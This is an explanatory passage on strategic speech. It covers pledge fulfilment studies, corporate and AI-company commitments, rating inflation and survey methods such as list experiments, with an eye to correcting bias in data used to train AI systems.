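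The same could happen with rent caps. Suppose the mayor asks an economist whether a cap would reduce building. Yes and no are equally likely to be correct, and her research finds the correct answer 75% of the time. The mayor thinks there is an 80% chance that she is honest and a 20% chance that she works for landlords, in which case she will say that a cap reduces building whatever her research shows. Assume for the moment that honest economists report what they find. By Bayes' rule, her answer then changes the mayor's opinion of her as follows.

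| What the economist says | What turns out to be true | Chance that she is honest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A cap reduces building | It does | 75 |
| A cap reduces building | It doesn't | 50 |
| A cap is harmless | Either | 100 |

The economist's reputation suffers if she warns against the cap and improves if she calls it harmless, whether or not she is right. An honest economist who has found that caps reduce building must therefore choose between giving good advice now and having influence later. If she cares enough about later influence, she will call the cap harmless. The mayor will realise this and stop believing economists who call the cap harmless, including those who believe it.

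Morris proves that an honest adviser's advice conveys nothing if future decisions matter enough to her compared with the present one, because trying harder to look honest makes her advice less informative.

Reputation can also lead biased advisers to give less biased advice and help the listener identify them. Morris finds that these benefits may or may not outweigh the harm. His result also depends on three conditions: the listener knows which way a biased adviser would lean, the adviser can't prove what she found, and the listener can't reward her for accuracy. An adviser who values telling the truth for its own sake is more likely to speak up.

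A system that corrects for bias should be suspicious of economists who call rent caps harmless, as well as those who warn against them, because honest economists who fear for their reputations give too few warnings. If its developers know that some economists work for landlords, they could easily make it correct in the wrong direction by having it discount every warning.

### The candidate, the company and the guest

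The mayoral candidate in front of the tenants wants to seem as strong a supporter of rent caps as possible, whatever she thinks of them, so a constant, modest b does not describe her. If lying had no consequences for her, the tenants could learn nothing about her private view from her pledge. They can learn something only if lying has a downside for her, such as her own discomfort or the votes she would lose by breaking her word. Morris's model may describe her too. She could care about tenants as much as they do, believe that caps would hurt them, and still make the pledge because otherwise they would take her for the landlords' candidate.

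The cement company's promise fits the lying-cost model better, since missing the 2035 target by more will probably be more embarrassing. A promise to halve emissions is also well short of the maximum, so the company has room to exaggerate. If all cement companies faced similar pressure, a regulator could discount all their promises by the same proportion. If some worry about their reputations much more than others do, that discount would be too harsh on some and too lenient on others.

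Braghieri's model suits the hotel guest better than Crawford and Sobel's, because the guest wanted the owner to think well of him. His review is subject to both pooling and scrambling. Pooling occurs because delighted guests and merely polite ones both give five stars, the top of the scale. Scrambling occurs because guests differ in how much they mind disappointing an owner. But he did not write the review for a recommender, so the recommender can discount it without leading him to exaggerate more, at least until guests learn how the recommender works.

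## How far campaign promises, company commitments and reviews match what lies behind them

A developer can't work out from theory how much real candidates, companies and guests exaggerate. Researchers have estimated this by comparing public statements with records that weren't made for the same audience, such as the laws a government passed, the fines a company paid, or what a customer told a platform privately. Most of these records show what the speaker later did, which is not always what they wanted.

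### How often parties keep their pledges

In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017) checked over 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries and found that parties that went on to govern kept a clear majority of theirs, at least in part. Yet in 31 of the 33 countries in one international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their election promises.

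They counted a statement as a pledge only if someone could later test it. This includes a promise to cut the basic rate of tax from 20% to 15%, but not one to respect families. They then looked for the outcome in laws, ministerial decrees, budgets and secondary sources.

Researchers agreed less on what counted as a pledge than on whether a pledge had been kept. Nine researchers who read the same Canadian manifesto found 99 pledges between them, and any two agreed on 74% of those on average. When seven researchers judged whether parties had kept 40 pledges, average agreement was 93%. But a country specialist had chosen the evidence for the others, so the 93% does not measure whether another specialist would have found the same evidence.

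The detailed counts below come from the accepted manuscript of Thomson and colleagues (2016), which covers a slightly smaller set of 18,743 pledges.

| Pledges by parties that went on to govern | Number | At least partly kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 countries | 8,547 | 59 |
| United Kingdom, single-party majorities | 575 | 86 |
| Sweden, single-party minorities | 129 | 87 |
| Sweden, majority coalition | 135 | 68 |
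| All 12 countries, pledges to leave something as it was | 755 | 89 |

Promises to leave something unchanged are easy to keep. Without them, the overall share of promises kept at least partly falls from 59% to 56%. "At least partly" is also a generous standard, since a party that promised a large tax cut and delivered a smaller one can get credit for it.

Parties that shared power kept fewer promises. After allowing for economic growth, time in office and other factors, Thomson and colleagues estimated that the odds of keeping a pledge in a majority coalition were about a third of those in a single-party majority government. At those odds, a party that would keep 80% of its pledges when governing alone would keep about 58% in a coalition. So some of the broken promises that voters take for lies are ones the party could not get its coalition partners to accept.

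International constraints also seem to affect whether parties keep their pledges. Thomson and Schneider (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept?*, studied thousands of pledges in twelve democracies over more than four decades and found that governing parties kept a smaller share in countries with more globalised economies. One of their cases is the British Conservatives' pledge to cut net migration to the "tens of thousands". In office, the party faced EU rules on free movement and employers who relied on migrant workers.

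British governments have kept, at least in part, about six in seven of the specific promises in the manifestos they were elected on, so it is wrong to believe that such promises from winning parties are empty.

### What a kept pledge says about private preference

If the mayoral candidate wins and enacts the three percent cap, she may have done so because she wanted it or because the tenants would vote her out if she didn't. Thomson and Schneider found that governing parties that keep fewer of their promises tend to lose more votes. In a survey experiment in the United States, voters punished a politician who broke a clear promise even after reading about international constraints that made it hard to keep. Because voters punish broken promises, even insincere candidates have a reason to keep theirs.

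A kept pledge may reveal little about what a politician privately wants. Suppose, for example, that half of the mayoral candidates who pledge a rent cap privately want one. Once elected, 80% of these supporters keep the pledge, and 60% of the private opponents keep it too because they fear the voters. The pledge then helps tenants predict their rents, since 70% of the mayors who made it enact the cap. But seeing a mayor enact the cap raises the probability that she wanted it only from 50% to 57%, while seeing her abandon it lowers the probability to 33%.

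A party's promises can also be fulfilled without much effort on its part. In Germany, 45% of opposition parties' pledges were at least partly fulfilled, because a governing party had promised something similar, nobody objected to the policy, or the government took up a popular idea. A governing party's fulfilment rate should therefore be compared with a baseline like this one rather than with zero.

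A party may fail to fulfil a pledge that it meant. Republican platforms in the United States have regularly promised a constitutional amendment banning abortion, which would have needed unrealistically large majorities in both houses of Congress. Thomson and colleagues observe that such pledges signal commitment to key supporters. The people who wrote the platforms may have wanted the amendment while expecting never to get it. An AI system that judged sincerity by whether pledges were fulfilled would count this one as insincere even if they meant it.

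Pledge studies also leave out statements too vague to test, and parties can decide how much of a manifesto to keep vague. Thomson and Schneider report that election programmes are noticeably vaguer in highly globalised economies, and that in their experiments politicians lost less support for breaking a vague pledge than for breaking a precise one. If parties respond to scrutiny by making fewer checkable promises, their fulfilment rate could hold steady while their manifestos become less informative. A language model trained on manifestos is trained on the vague passages as well as the testable pledges.

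### The same candidate before two audiences

Strategic speech can also be measured by comparing what the same speaker says to different audiences. French parliamentary elections are unusually well suited to this because candidates send voters a two-page manifesto before the first round, and those who reach the runoff write another about a week later. Few people change their political convictions in a week, so differences between the two manifestos mostly reflect whom the candidate now has to persuade.

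Le Pennec (2024), in *Strategic Campaign Communication*, analysed 30,000 of these manifestos by computer. Candidates generally kept to their party's line and to their own earlier platform, which suggests that contradicting either hurts a candidate. When they needed a broader electorate, they gave more space to neutral subjects. Le Pennec concluded more bluntly in an earlier version of the paper that candidates court unsympathetic voters by advertising non-policy issues, such as local matters and their personal qualities, instead of moderating their positions. The shift is larger among candidates with fewer base voters in their district.

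The findings of a later, larger study, *Keep your Enemies Closer* (Di Tella, Kotti and colleagues, 2023), seem at first to conflict with this. The researchers used 57,000 manifestos from French parliamentary and local elections, and the websites of candidates for the US House of Representatives. They scored each word by how much more often one side of politics used it than the other, then averaged the scores over each text. Between the primary and the general election, Democrats moved towards the centre by 0.33 standard deviations and Republicans by 0.42. French candidates of the left, right and far right also moved towards the centre.

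The two findings can be reconciled because, on this measure, talking less about politics looks the same as becoming more moderate. Suppose 10% of the words in a right-wing manifesto score +1 and the rest score zero, for an average of 0.10. In the runoff, the candidate replaces half of the partisan words with the names of villages in his district. His average falls to 0.05, although he has not withdrawn any policies.

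Changing the subject can't explain everything, though. Di Tella and colleagues also compared races where two possible opponents had almost tied for the last place in the runoff, so chance largely decided which one the leading candidate faced. In France, the leader's ideological language moved 0.46 standard deviations closer to the opponent who had qualified than to the one who had just missed out. A centrist moved left against a left-wing opponent and right against a right-wing one, whereas filling a manifesto with village names would have moved its language towards the centre in both cases.

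The American part of the study found no such adjustment in ideology, but its test could hardly have detected one. A Republican is usually to the right of both leading candidates in the Democratic primary, so any step to the left moves him closer to both by the same amount. The American Economic Association's *Moving toward the center* (2025) nonetheless describes the result as US politicians rarely moving towards their opponent's ideology. Di Tella and colleagues did find that American candidates adjusted the complexity of their language to suit their actual opponent.

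A manifesto's audience can include donors as well as voters. France unexpectedly banned corporate campaign donations in 1995. *How Bans on Corporate Political Donations Influence Campaign Platforms* (Cagé, Le Pennec and Mougin, 2026) compares how manifestos changed between 1993 and 1997 for candidates who had relied on such donations and for those who had not. Candidates who lost donations wrote less about their own district and more about national politics. The effect was modest. Losing one standard deviation of donations lowered the weight on local references by 13% of a standard deviation. Candidates from smaller parties who lost donations also used more extreme language. They may have been courting more ideological donors, or they may have felt freer to say what they thought, in which case their later manifestos were more sincere.

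Le Pennec found suggestive evidence that candidates who moderated their message in the runoff performed better in office, including in serving constituents. If so, a strategic adjustment can reveal something about the candidate who makes it. Someone who works out what undecided voters in her district care about may also be good at looking after them. A developer who stripped out the adjustment to recover the "real" manifesto would lose that information.

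### Speeches and votes

Legislators' votes are an imperfect check on their speeches because, although votes help decide what becomes law, party leaders watch them closely. In *Estimating Intra-Party Preferences* (2017), Schwarz, Traber and Benoit compared speeches and votes on a major energy bill in the Swiss parliament, on which members had spoken and voted many times. They placed each member on one scale based on speeches and another based on votes. Members of the same party differed more in their speeches than in their votes, and constituents' opinions about energy policy helped to explain the difference.

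Party leaders are less likely to punish a member for speaking freely than for voting the wrong way, so the speeches may be closer to what members privately thought. Members may also have been performing for voters at home, which would fit the link with constituency opinion equally well. Either way, in a parliament with strong parties, it would be a mistake to assume that members' votes are more sincere than their speeches.

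Legislators' votes are easy to predict. *Framework of Voting Prediction of Parliament Members* (Mizrahi, Berkovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports 78–85% precision in predicting individual votes from facts about the bill and the member, including party affiliation. Its data covered more than five million votes from Canada, Israel, Tunisia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A member who votes as her party affiliation would predict may agree with the party or may simply be obeying it.

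Votes also change with the electoral calendar. Di Tella and colleagues cite work by Barry Burden showing that members of the US House voted more moderately after their 1992 primaries than before them. Before the primaries, members had to win over their own party's voters, and afterwards they faced the wider electorate. If members changed both what they said and how they voted when their audience changed, agreement between the two is weak evidence that either was sincere.

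What politicians choose to talk about is a better guide to their conduct. Thomson and colleagues describe research by Tracy Sulkin, who found that the issues US congressional candidates emphasised in their campaigns correlated with their legislative activity on those issues once in office. The French donation ban is a partial counterexample. Cagé and colleagues found that the ban changed what candidates wrote in their manifestos, but they found no significant effect on elected members' questions to the government or speeches in debates. However, the candidates whose manifestos changed most had almost no chance of winning, so most of those elected had shifted their rhetoric little.

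### Companies that promised to serve everyone

Nobody has studied company commitments the way Thomson and co-authors studied parties' campaign promises. Researchers have instead studied particular sets of commitments, and their measures vary considerably.

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement committing its signatories to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Raghunandan and Rajgopal, in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (2024), found that the signatories had violated environmental and labour rules more often, and had paid more in penalties, than other companies in the same industries.

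This measures conduct, which government agencies recorded for their own purposes. It shows that signing was a poor indicator of good behaviour, but not that signatories behaved worse because they had signed, or that their executives were insincere. Companies with a bad record have more to gain from a reassuring statement, and some of the executives who signed may have meant to improve. Inspectors may also pay more attention to famous companies.

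In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Bebchuk and Tallarita asked companies who had decided to sign. Of the 48 that replied, only one said its board had approved the decision. A board would normally expect to vote on a real change in a company's purpose, so Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the chief executives did not think they were making one. If they were right, most of these promises lacked the company's own authority.

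### Vague commitments on climate

*How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions, and Reputation Risk* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) studied the annual reports of large companies using ClimateBert, a language model adapted to text about climate. The model found paragraphs containing a climate commitment and classified each as specific or not. A company's score was the share of its commitments that were not specific.

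The score measures disclosure. "Cheap talk" has a narrower meaning here than in economic theory, where even a precise statement can be cheap talk. The cement company's promise gives a quantity and a date, so it would probably count as specific and improve the company's score, even though the managers don't intend to keep it in full.

Bingler and colleagues also compared the scores with what the companies did, and found that those with vaguer commitments tended to have faster growth in emissions. So vagueness seems to be some evidence of a company's conduct. The relationship is an average across many companies, and it could weaken if companies learned that analysts were scoring them for specificity, because adding a date to a promise costs much less than replacing a kiln.

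### AI companies and the White House

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects including safety testing and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned these into a detailed scoring scheme and applied it to 16 companies. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 52%.

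The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed in public, so these percentages don't measure fulfilment as the rates for government pledges do. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may have protected their weights poorly, while others may have protected them well but kept their methods secret, which is a common policy in computer security. The researchers acknowledge that what companies have done to fulfil the commitments "remains highly uncertain based on public information", more than two years after the first companies signed.

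The commitments were also often worded so vaguely that the researchers could not be sure what a company had to do to satisfy them. Thomson and co-authors would have excluded such statements from their data as untestable. The White House created no mechanism for monitoring the companies or informing the public. Outsiders can check a government's promise by looking up the law, but to check an AI company's promise they mostly have to rely on further statements by the company, written for much the same audience as the original promise.

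A high score still has some value because a detailed account of safety testing gives critics more to check than no account would, and a false one could embarrass the company later. But the scores also partly reflect the size and habits of a company's communications department, which makes them an imperfect guide for a developer or regulator trying to estimate how much the company privately cares about safety.

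### Ratings that rise without better service

Reviews are better documented than company promises because review platforms can ask the same customer for feedback both publicly and privately.

In *Reputation Inflation* (2022), Filippas, Horton and Golden found that buyers' average ratings of sellers had risen substantially over time in five online marketplaces. To test whether sellers had improved or buyers had lowered their standards, they trained a model to predict star ratings from the comments that employers wrote about freelancers in one marketplace. They trained it on reviews from a short period, then applied it to reviews from other years. If employers had become happier, their comments should have become warmer in step with their ratings.

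Suppose the average rating rose from 4.0 to 4.8, but the later comments would have earned only 4.45 by the original standard. Better service would account for 0.45 of the rise and lower standards for the other 0.35, or about 44%. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, estimates that lower standards account for at least 35–45% of the actual rise. The true share could be higher, because employers may also have started writing kinder comments.

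The marketplace had also asked employers confidentially whether they would work with the freelancer again. About 24% of dissatisfied employers still gave four or more stars in public. Employers were candid while their answers stayed private, but once the platform began to publish this feedback, it started to inflate too. This is unusually direct evidence that the audience caused the distortion, because the audience changed while the people, the work and the question stayed much the same.

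Filippas and colleagues explain the steady rise with a model in which giving bad feedback is unpleasant or risky for the person who gives it, and what counts as bad depends on what future employers will infer. When the average is 4.0, four stars does a freelancer little harm. Once considerate employers have pushed the average to 4.7, four stars looks like a warning, so an employer who doesn't want to harm the freelancer gives five. That raises the average again, and this repeats until most ratings are bunched at the top.

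A four-star rating from 2010 can reflect quite a different opinion from a four-star rating from 2020, so a correction estimated in one year will be wrong a few years later. If a dataset leaves out the dates, there is no way to tell the two ratings apart.

### Retaliation, courtesy, silence and fakery

Inflated ratings have several causes, and each calls for a different remedy. One cause, on platforms where both sides review each other, is fear of retaliation. A guest who criticises a host may get a bad review in return, which could make it harder to book his next stay. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems* reports a large experiment in which Airbnb tested a remedy. In the control group, each review appeared as soon as its author submitted it. In the treatment group, Airbnb hid reviews until both the guest and the host had written one, so that neither could react to the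 other's.

Hiding the reviews made people less likely to retaliate or to return praise for praise, and ratings fell as a result. People also wrote more reviews, either because they were curious about the other side's review or because they wanted their own to appear. The experiment shows that some of the earlier ratings were responses to a review and not just to a stay.

Reviewers may still be polite when they have no retaliation to fear. The hotel guest was being courteous to an owner who would eventually read his review, not protecting himself from a bad review in return. Only a private channel would have let him be candid. The confidential question in the freelance marketplace offered one, but it removed both the risk of retaliation and the embarrassment of open criticism, so the gap between private and public answers there reflects both.

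Reviews can also mislead because some guests never post one. In a separate randomised experiment, Airbnb offered guests a coupon for reviewing listings that had no reviews yet. The additional reviews were more negative on average, which implies that guests who post without being paid are more satisfied than those who don't. In the earlier example of 1,000 hotel stays, every guest posted a review. If half of the 300 dissatisfied guests had posted nothing, 82% of the reviewers would have had a good stay, compared with 70% of all guests. This can happen even if every review is honest, so decoding the reviews won't fix it. The platform has to hear from the guests who stayed silent, or at least estimate how many there were.

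Some reviewers never stayed at the hotel they reviewed. In *Promotional Reviews* (2014), Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier compared reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, where only customers could post, and on TripAdvisor, where anyone could. Independent hotels with a single owner have the most to gain from fake reviews, because the owner keeps the profits and has no chain's reputation to protect. These hotels had relatively more positive reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia, and their neighbours had relatively more negative ones. This suggests that some owners posted fake praise of their own hotels and fake criticism of their competitors. A fake review doesn't reflect any guest's preference, so a recommender should try to discard it rather than correct it.

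### Size, direction and uniformity

To correct for distortion in a kind of statement, a developer needs to know the distortion's size and direction, and whether it is similar across speakers. The evidence on these points is uneven.

| | Size | Direction | Uniformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign statements | Governing parties fail to deliver about 41% of specific pledges, often for reasons other than insincerity | Towards the voters and donors who matter at the time | Varies with the electorate, the opponent and the party's resources |
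| Company commitments | Mostly unknown, because many scores measure disclosure | Towards looking responsible | Disclosure scores for AI companies range from 13% to 83% |
| Reviews | Lower standards explain at least 35–45% of the rise in one marketplace | Mostly upwards, though fake reviews go both ways | Varies with the platform's rules, the year and the reviewer |

The gaps for campaign promises, company commitments and reviews can't be ranked by size because they don't all measure the same thing. A guest who adds a star out of kindness distorts their report of the stay, but a pledge that a coalition partner blocked isn't a distorted report.

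Reviews are the best candidates for correction because the usual direction of their bias is known, platforms can change the audience in an experiment, and public ratings can be checked against confidential answers. The correction would have to be specific to a platform and a period, and it would still work better for averages than for individuals. A rule that lowered every rating would misjudge the three quarters of dissatisfied employers who did not give a high public rating.

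How a developer should read campaign statements depends on whether the aim is to predict a government's conduct or to infer a politician's private preferences. Specific pledges, taken literally, predict conduct fairly well, especially if one party governs alone, and discounting them heavily because "politicians lie" would make the predictions worse. The direction in which politicians distort their private preferences changes with the audience, sometimes within a week, so a fixed correction would be wrong for half of a two-round campaign.

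Company commitments are the hardest of the three to interpret. They obviously overstate what companies will do, but nobody knows by how much, or how much this varies between companies. The cement company's measured emissions are a better guide to what it will do than its commitments.

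## How social pressure changes the opinions people report

Researchers can rarely check a stated opinion against what the person later does. For example, a tenant who tells a packed hall that she supports a rent cap may never do anything that shows whether she meant it. To measure how much an audience affects people's answers, researchers therefore compare what people say when others can identify them with what they say when nobody can.

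### Reputation and self-expression

Kuran's book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) gives the best-known account of why people's public and private answers differ. He argues that people deciding what to say in public consider how much they would like the resulting policy, how the statement would affect their reputation, and how much they value expressing themselves honestly. Pretending makes people feel resentful and humiliated, and they feel worse the further they depart from their real view.

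In a large group, one person's statement hardly affects the policy, so people deciding what to say weigh their reputation against honesty. The effect on their reputation depends on how many people are on each side, because each side's members reward those who agree with them and punish those who don't. A tenant who dislikes rent caps may applaud them while nearly everyone else does, and admit her doubts once enough others have. The share of open opponents at which she switches is her threshold.

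Suppose the social penalty for openly opposing a cap is 100 points if nobody else does, and falls by one point for every 1% of people who do. A tenant who values honesty at 80 points will speak out once 20% of people have, and one who values it at 30 points will wait until 70% have. Two tenants who dislike caps equally can still have different thresholds, because one cares more about being liked or finds it harder to pretend.

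She could also say nothing. Kuran calls this self-censorship and distinguishes it from preference falsification. A dataset would then lack her view, but it wouldn't contain a false one, as it would if she applauded.

### A cascade among ten people

In *Now Out of Never* (1991), an article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, Kuran showed how suddenly public opinion can change. He imagined ten people with these thresholds, in percent:

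$$0,\ 20,\ 20,\ 30,\ 40,\ 50,\ 60,\ 70,\ 80,\ 100$$

The first person opposes the government whatever anyone else does, so open opposition is 10%. Nobody else will join him until it reaches at least 20%, so the other nine people keep supporting the government in public.

Suppose that one of the two people with a threshold of 20 has a bad day at a government office, and her threshold drops to 10. She joins the first person, which brings opposition to 20%. The other person at 20 then joins and brings it to 30%, so the person at 30 joins too, and so on up to the person at 80. Opposition stops at 90%, because the last person would join only if it had already reached 100%.

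Only one person's private feelings changed on the bad day, and only slightly. But a model trained on what these ten people said before that day would learn that nine in ten support the government, while one trained on what they said afterwards would learn that nine in ten oppose it.

People are not necessarily more honest in the later text, either. Kuran points out that after a revolution, people who were content with the old government have a reason to claim that they always hated it. The person with a threshold of 80 may be one of them. A developer who prefers recent data because it is up to date would therefore replace one distortion with another.

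People who falsify a preference usually have to misrepresent what they know as well. To convince an audience that she favours trade quotas, a speaker has to give facts and arguments for quotas and keep quiet about the facts against them. Even if a developer worked out that she was pretending and changed the label on her speech, the one-sided arguments would still be in the training data. Kuran thinks that young people who hear only what their elders feel safe to say may grow up sincerely supporting a policy their elders privately disliked, at which point there is no hidden opposition for anyone to infer.

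The theory's main weakness is that nobody can observe thresholds in advance. Afterwards, someone can explain any revolution, or the lack of one, by claiming that thresholds did or didn't fall far enough. Kuran accepts that his theory can't predict when revolutions will happen. He treats this as a testable claim, which a theory that correctly predicted their timing would disprove. That is a weak test, because people could fail to predict revolutions for many other reasons. Experiments on parts of the theory give better evidence.

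### Mistaken beliefs about the majority

A threshold depends on how much opposition a person thinks there is, and people can badly misjudge this. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that young Saudi men underestimated their peers' support for women working outside the home. They then told some of the men, chosen at random, how high that support really was. According to Braghieri's summary, married men who heard this became more willing to let their wives take jobs.

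Because the men who heard the figure were chosen at random, the information must have caused the change. Some men may have approved all along and stopped worrying about the neighbours, as Kuran's theory implies. Others may have taken their peers' approval as a reason to think better of women working, in which case their private preferences changed too.

Social pressure can also keep people from voicing views that many others find offensive. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) found that Donald Trump's rise and 2016 election victory made more Americans willing to express anti-immigration views in public. They suggest that the election showed people how common those views already were. If so, a developer comparing American web text from 2014 and 2018 could mistake a change in what people were willing to say for a change in what they wanted.

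### List experiments

To measure this distortion, researchers need to ask a sensitive question without learning any individual's answer. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) explains the list experiment, the most popular method for this in political science, using a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election. Interviewers read some respondents a list of four harmless events, such as seeing campaign posters near home or discussing the campaign with a chief. They said how many of the four had happened to them, but not which ones.

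A second group heard the same list with a fifth item, which was receiving money from a party or politician. For a third group, the fifth item was voting for a party or politician because of such money. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, each group should have experienced about as many of the four harmless events on average. Any difference in their average counts should therefore come from the fifth item.

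| List that respondents heard | People | Average count | Implied share for the fifth item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four harmless items | 622 | 1.73 | |
| Four items and receiving money | 653 | 1.93 | 20% |
| Four items and voting because of money | 569 | 1.96 | 23% |

These averages come from the counts that Blair and colleagues report. The survey also asked about both forms of vote buying directly. The direct answers roughly matched the list estimate for receiving money, but were clearly lower than the list estimate for voting because of it. Kenyans seem to have been willing to admit that a politician paid them, but less willing to admit that the money influenced their vote.

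The table also shows more people apparently selling their votes than receiving any money, which makes no sense. The likely reason is noise, since both percentages have a margin of error of about ten points either way and the true order could easily be the reverse. List experiments are noisy because only part of the sample hears the sensitive item, and the harmless items add random variation to everyone's count. Blair and colleagues calculate that a typical list experiment is about 14 times as variable as a direct question, so it would need 28,000 respondents to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000.

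The method also fails to protect some people. Twelve respondents said that all five events on the list that included receiving money had happened to them, so the interviewer knew they had received money.

### Randomized response and simpler kinds of privacy

Randomized response, which dates from the 1960s, uses chance instead of a list to hide each person's answer. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of 1,000 raters have ever picked a chatbot's answer because they thought their employer preferred it. Each rater privately flips a coin, then says "yes" regardless of the truth if it lands heads, or answers honestly if it lands tails.

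If 620 of 1,000 people say yes, about 500 of them said it because of the coin. The other 120 came from the 500 or so who answered honestly, so the estimated share is 120/500, or 24%. An employer who sees that a particular rater said yes learns little, because the coin is the more likely reason. The margin of error is about six points, compared with less than three for a direct question that everyone answered truthfully.

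Both methods estimate how common something is in a group. A developer would learn from them that about a quarter of the raters had deferred to their employer, but not which raters, so the developer couldn't use them to relabel individual comparisons.

Simpler privacy methods let researchers keep each person's answer. Researchers have given respondents secret ballots, put up a barrier between them and the interviewer, or played the questions through headphones. None of these methods adds noise, and Blair and colleagues think they may be the best choice when people are worried about the interviewer or bystanders. They help less when people are worried about an authority that can later match answers to names, as an employer with a log of every rater's picks could.

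### The usual size of the bias

Blair and colleagues tried to find every list experiment run by the end of 2017. For 264 of these, they could compare the list estimate with answers to a direct question on a topic where the researchers expected people to misreport their views or behaviour. In the table below, a positive number means more people claimed the view or behaviour when asked directly.

| Subject | Expected error | Average difference (points) | 95% interval | Experiments |
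|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling votes | Too few admit it | −8 | −13 to −4 | 19 |
| Turning out to vote | Too many claim it | +7 | −1 to +14 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Too few admit it | +4 | −2 to +9 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Too few admit it | −1 | −7 to +4 | 12 |
| Opposing an authoritarian regime | Too few admit it | −8 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
| Supporting an authoritarian regime | Too many claim it | +14 | +7 to +21 | 21 |
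| All topics | Too few admit it | −4 | −5 to −2 | 196 |
| All topics | Too many claim it | +12 | +8 to +15 | 68 |

The figures above come from the article's summary table, and *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* confirms them. The article's text misstates a few of its results.

Blair and colleagues conclude that the bias is typically smaller than ten percentage points, much less than the popular idea that people lie to pollsters would suggest. But a ten-point error can still reverse a majority, so developers would have reason to worry if they used survey answers to decide between two close options.

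The researchers were surprised that people seemed to admit racial and religious prejudice about as readily when asked directly as in list experiments. People who hold such views may not mind saying so. Or they may hide their prejudice from themselves, which a list experiment can't fix because respondents still know what they are counting. The experiments may also have missed a real bias. With 1,000 respondents, a list experiment is more accurate than a direct question only if the bias exceeds 5.6 percentage points, and 98 of the 264 experiments were so small that asking directly would probably have been more accurate. Blair and colleagues say the evidence rules out average biases of 10 or 15 points in most cases, but not smaller ones.

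An inaccurate answer can also be an honest mistake. In 1952, 74% of respondents to the first American National Election Study said they had voted, but official turnout was 63%. Blair and colleagues suspect that most errors of this kind come from faulty memory, and a guarantee of anonymity won't help someone who misremembers.

One proposed way to predict whether a sensitive question will cause trouble is to check four conditions. The respondent must have somebody in mind, think that this person could learn the answer, think that the person prefers a particular answer, and expect to suffer for not giving it. If any of these is missing, a direct question may work well. A rater comparing two recipes for lentil soup has no reason to fear anyone's reaction, but all four conditions hold for a rater who compares two answers about rent control for an employer with known views and a history of dismissing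 people.

### Surveys in China and Russia

The largest average bias in the table concerns support for authoritarian regimes, where people can be imprisoned for a wrong answer. This bias matters for models scored against the World Values Survey, as Czolgowski and Iyasele's were. Nicholson and Huang's *Making the List* (2022) reports that 94.6% of Chinese respondents in the survey's 2018 round said they had a great deal or quite a lot of trust in their national government.

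Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, asked people directly about the Chinese Communist Party and found support above 90%, as other researchers had. In list experiments, support was between 50% and 70%. Respondents also hid their fear of repression, which 8% said would keep them from protesting when asked directly, compared with about 40% in the list experiment.

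Other studies differ on the size of the gap. Wenfang Tang added a list experiment to the 2012–13 World Values Survey in China and found only four percentage points more distrust than direct questions did. Hickel's *Support for government in China* collects later estimates, which range from 62% trust in national leaders to 77% support for the central government. The studies asked about different things in different years, so some of this variation may be real. But a developer still wouldn't know whether to lower a figure of 95% by four points or by more than thirty.

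Carter and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound on real support, since someone frightened enough may lie even about a count. But careless respondents can lower the estimate, so it may not be an upper bound. Suppose that 90% of people sincerely support the government, and that one respondent in five gives the same number however many items are on the list. Those respondents don't count the extra item, so the experiment finds only 72% support. A researcher comparing this with the direct answers would conclude that 18 points of support were fake, although nobody had lied. The same carelessness would reduce a true 10% only to 8%, so list experiments are more trustworthy for rare behaviour than for popular governments.

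In Russia, Timothy Frye and colleagues estimated from list experiments that about 80% of people supported Vladimir Putin, compared with 87% when asked directly. That seven-point gap is within the ordinary range for sensitive questions in any country, so support for an authoritarian leader can be mostly sincere. The bias also varies too much to apply one discount to every authoritarian country. Blair and colleagues' model, based on the experiments they collected on such regimes, gives a wide range for a new case, in which direct questions could plausibly overstate support by as much as 42 points or understate it by as much as 14.

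### Braghieri's experiment with students

List experiments estimate how far the average answer is from the truth. Braghieri's experiment at two Californian universities also measured how much less a listener can learn from answers when people have an audience. He circulated a draft in 2021 and published the final version, with more students and some different results, in the *American Economic Review* in 2024.

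Students rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 0 to 10. Some statements were about topics that were sensitive on a liberal campus, such as removing all Confederate statues or paying reparations for slavery. Others, on subjects like import tariffs and school uniforms, were for comparison. Braghieri promised a randomly chosen group that nobody would ever connect their answers with their identities. He told the other group that about 200 fellow students would see their individual answers. In the last wave, he also showed this group their first and last names on the screen.

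Students who expected an audience moved slightly towards the view that their campus found more acceptable. The average answer to each of the study's eight sensitive statements moved by 0.11 to 0.33 points on the ten-point scale. An index of all eight moved by about 0.13 standard deviations, while the index of comparison statements hardly moved. The shift narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance if the question about blackface costumes is left out, so the evidence for it is not overwhelming.

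| | Draft (2021) | Published study (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Students giving opinions | First wave, 320 in the final count | 1,699 in three waves |
| Shift towards the accepted view (standard deviations) | 0.24 | About 0.13 |
| Reduction in mutual information (%) | 25 to 50 | 30 to 50 |

The average shift was about half as large in a sample five times the size. Effects often shrink when researchers repeat a small study, but the loss of information did not shrink.

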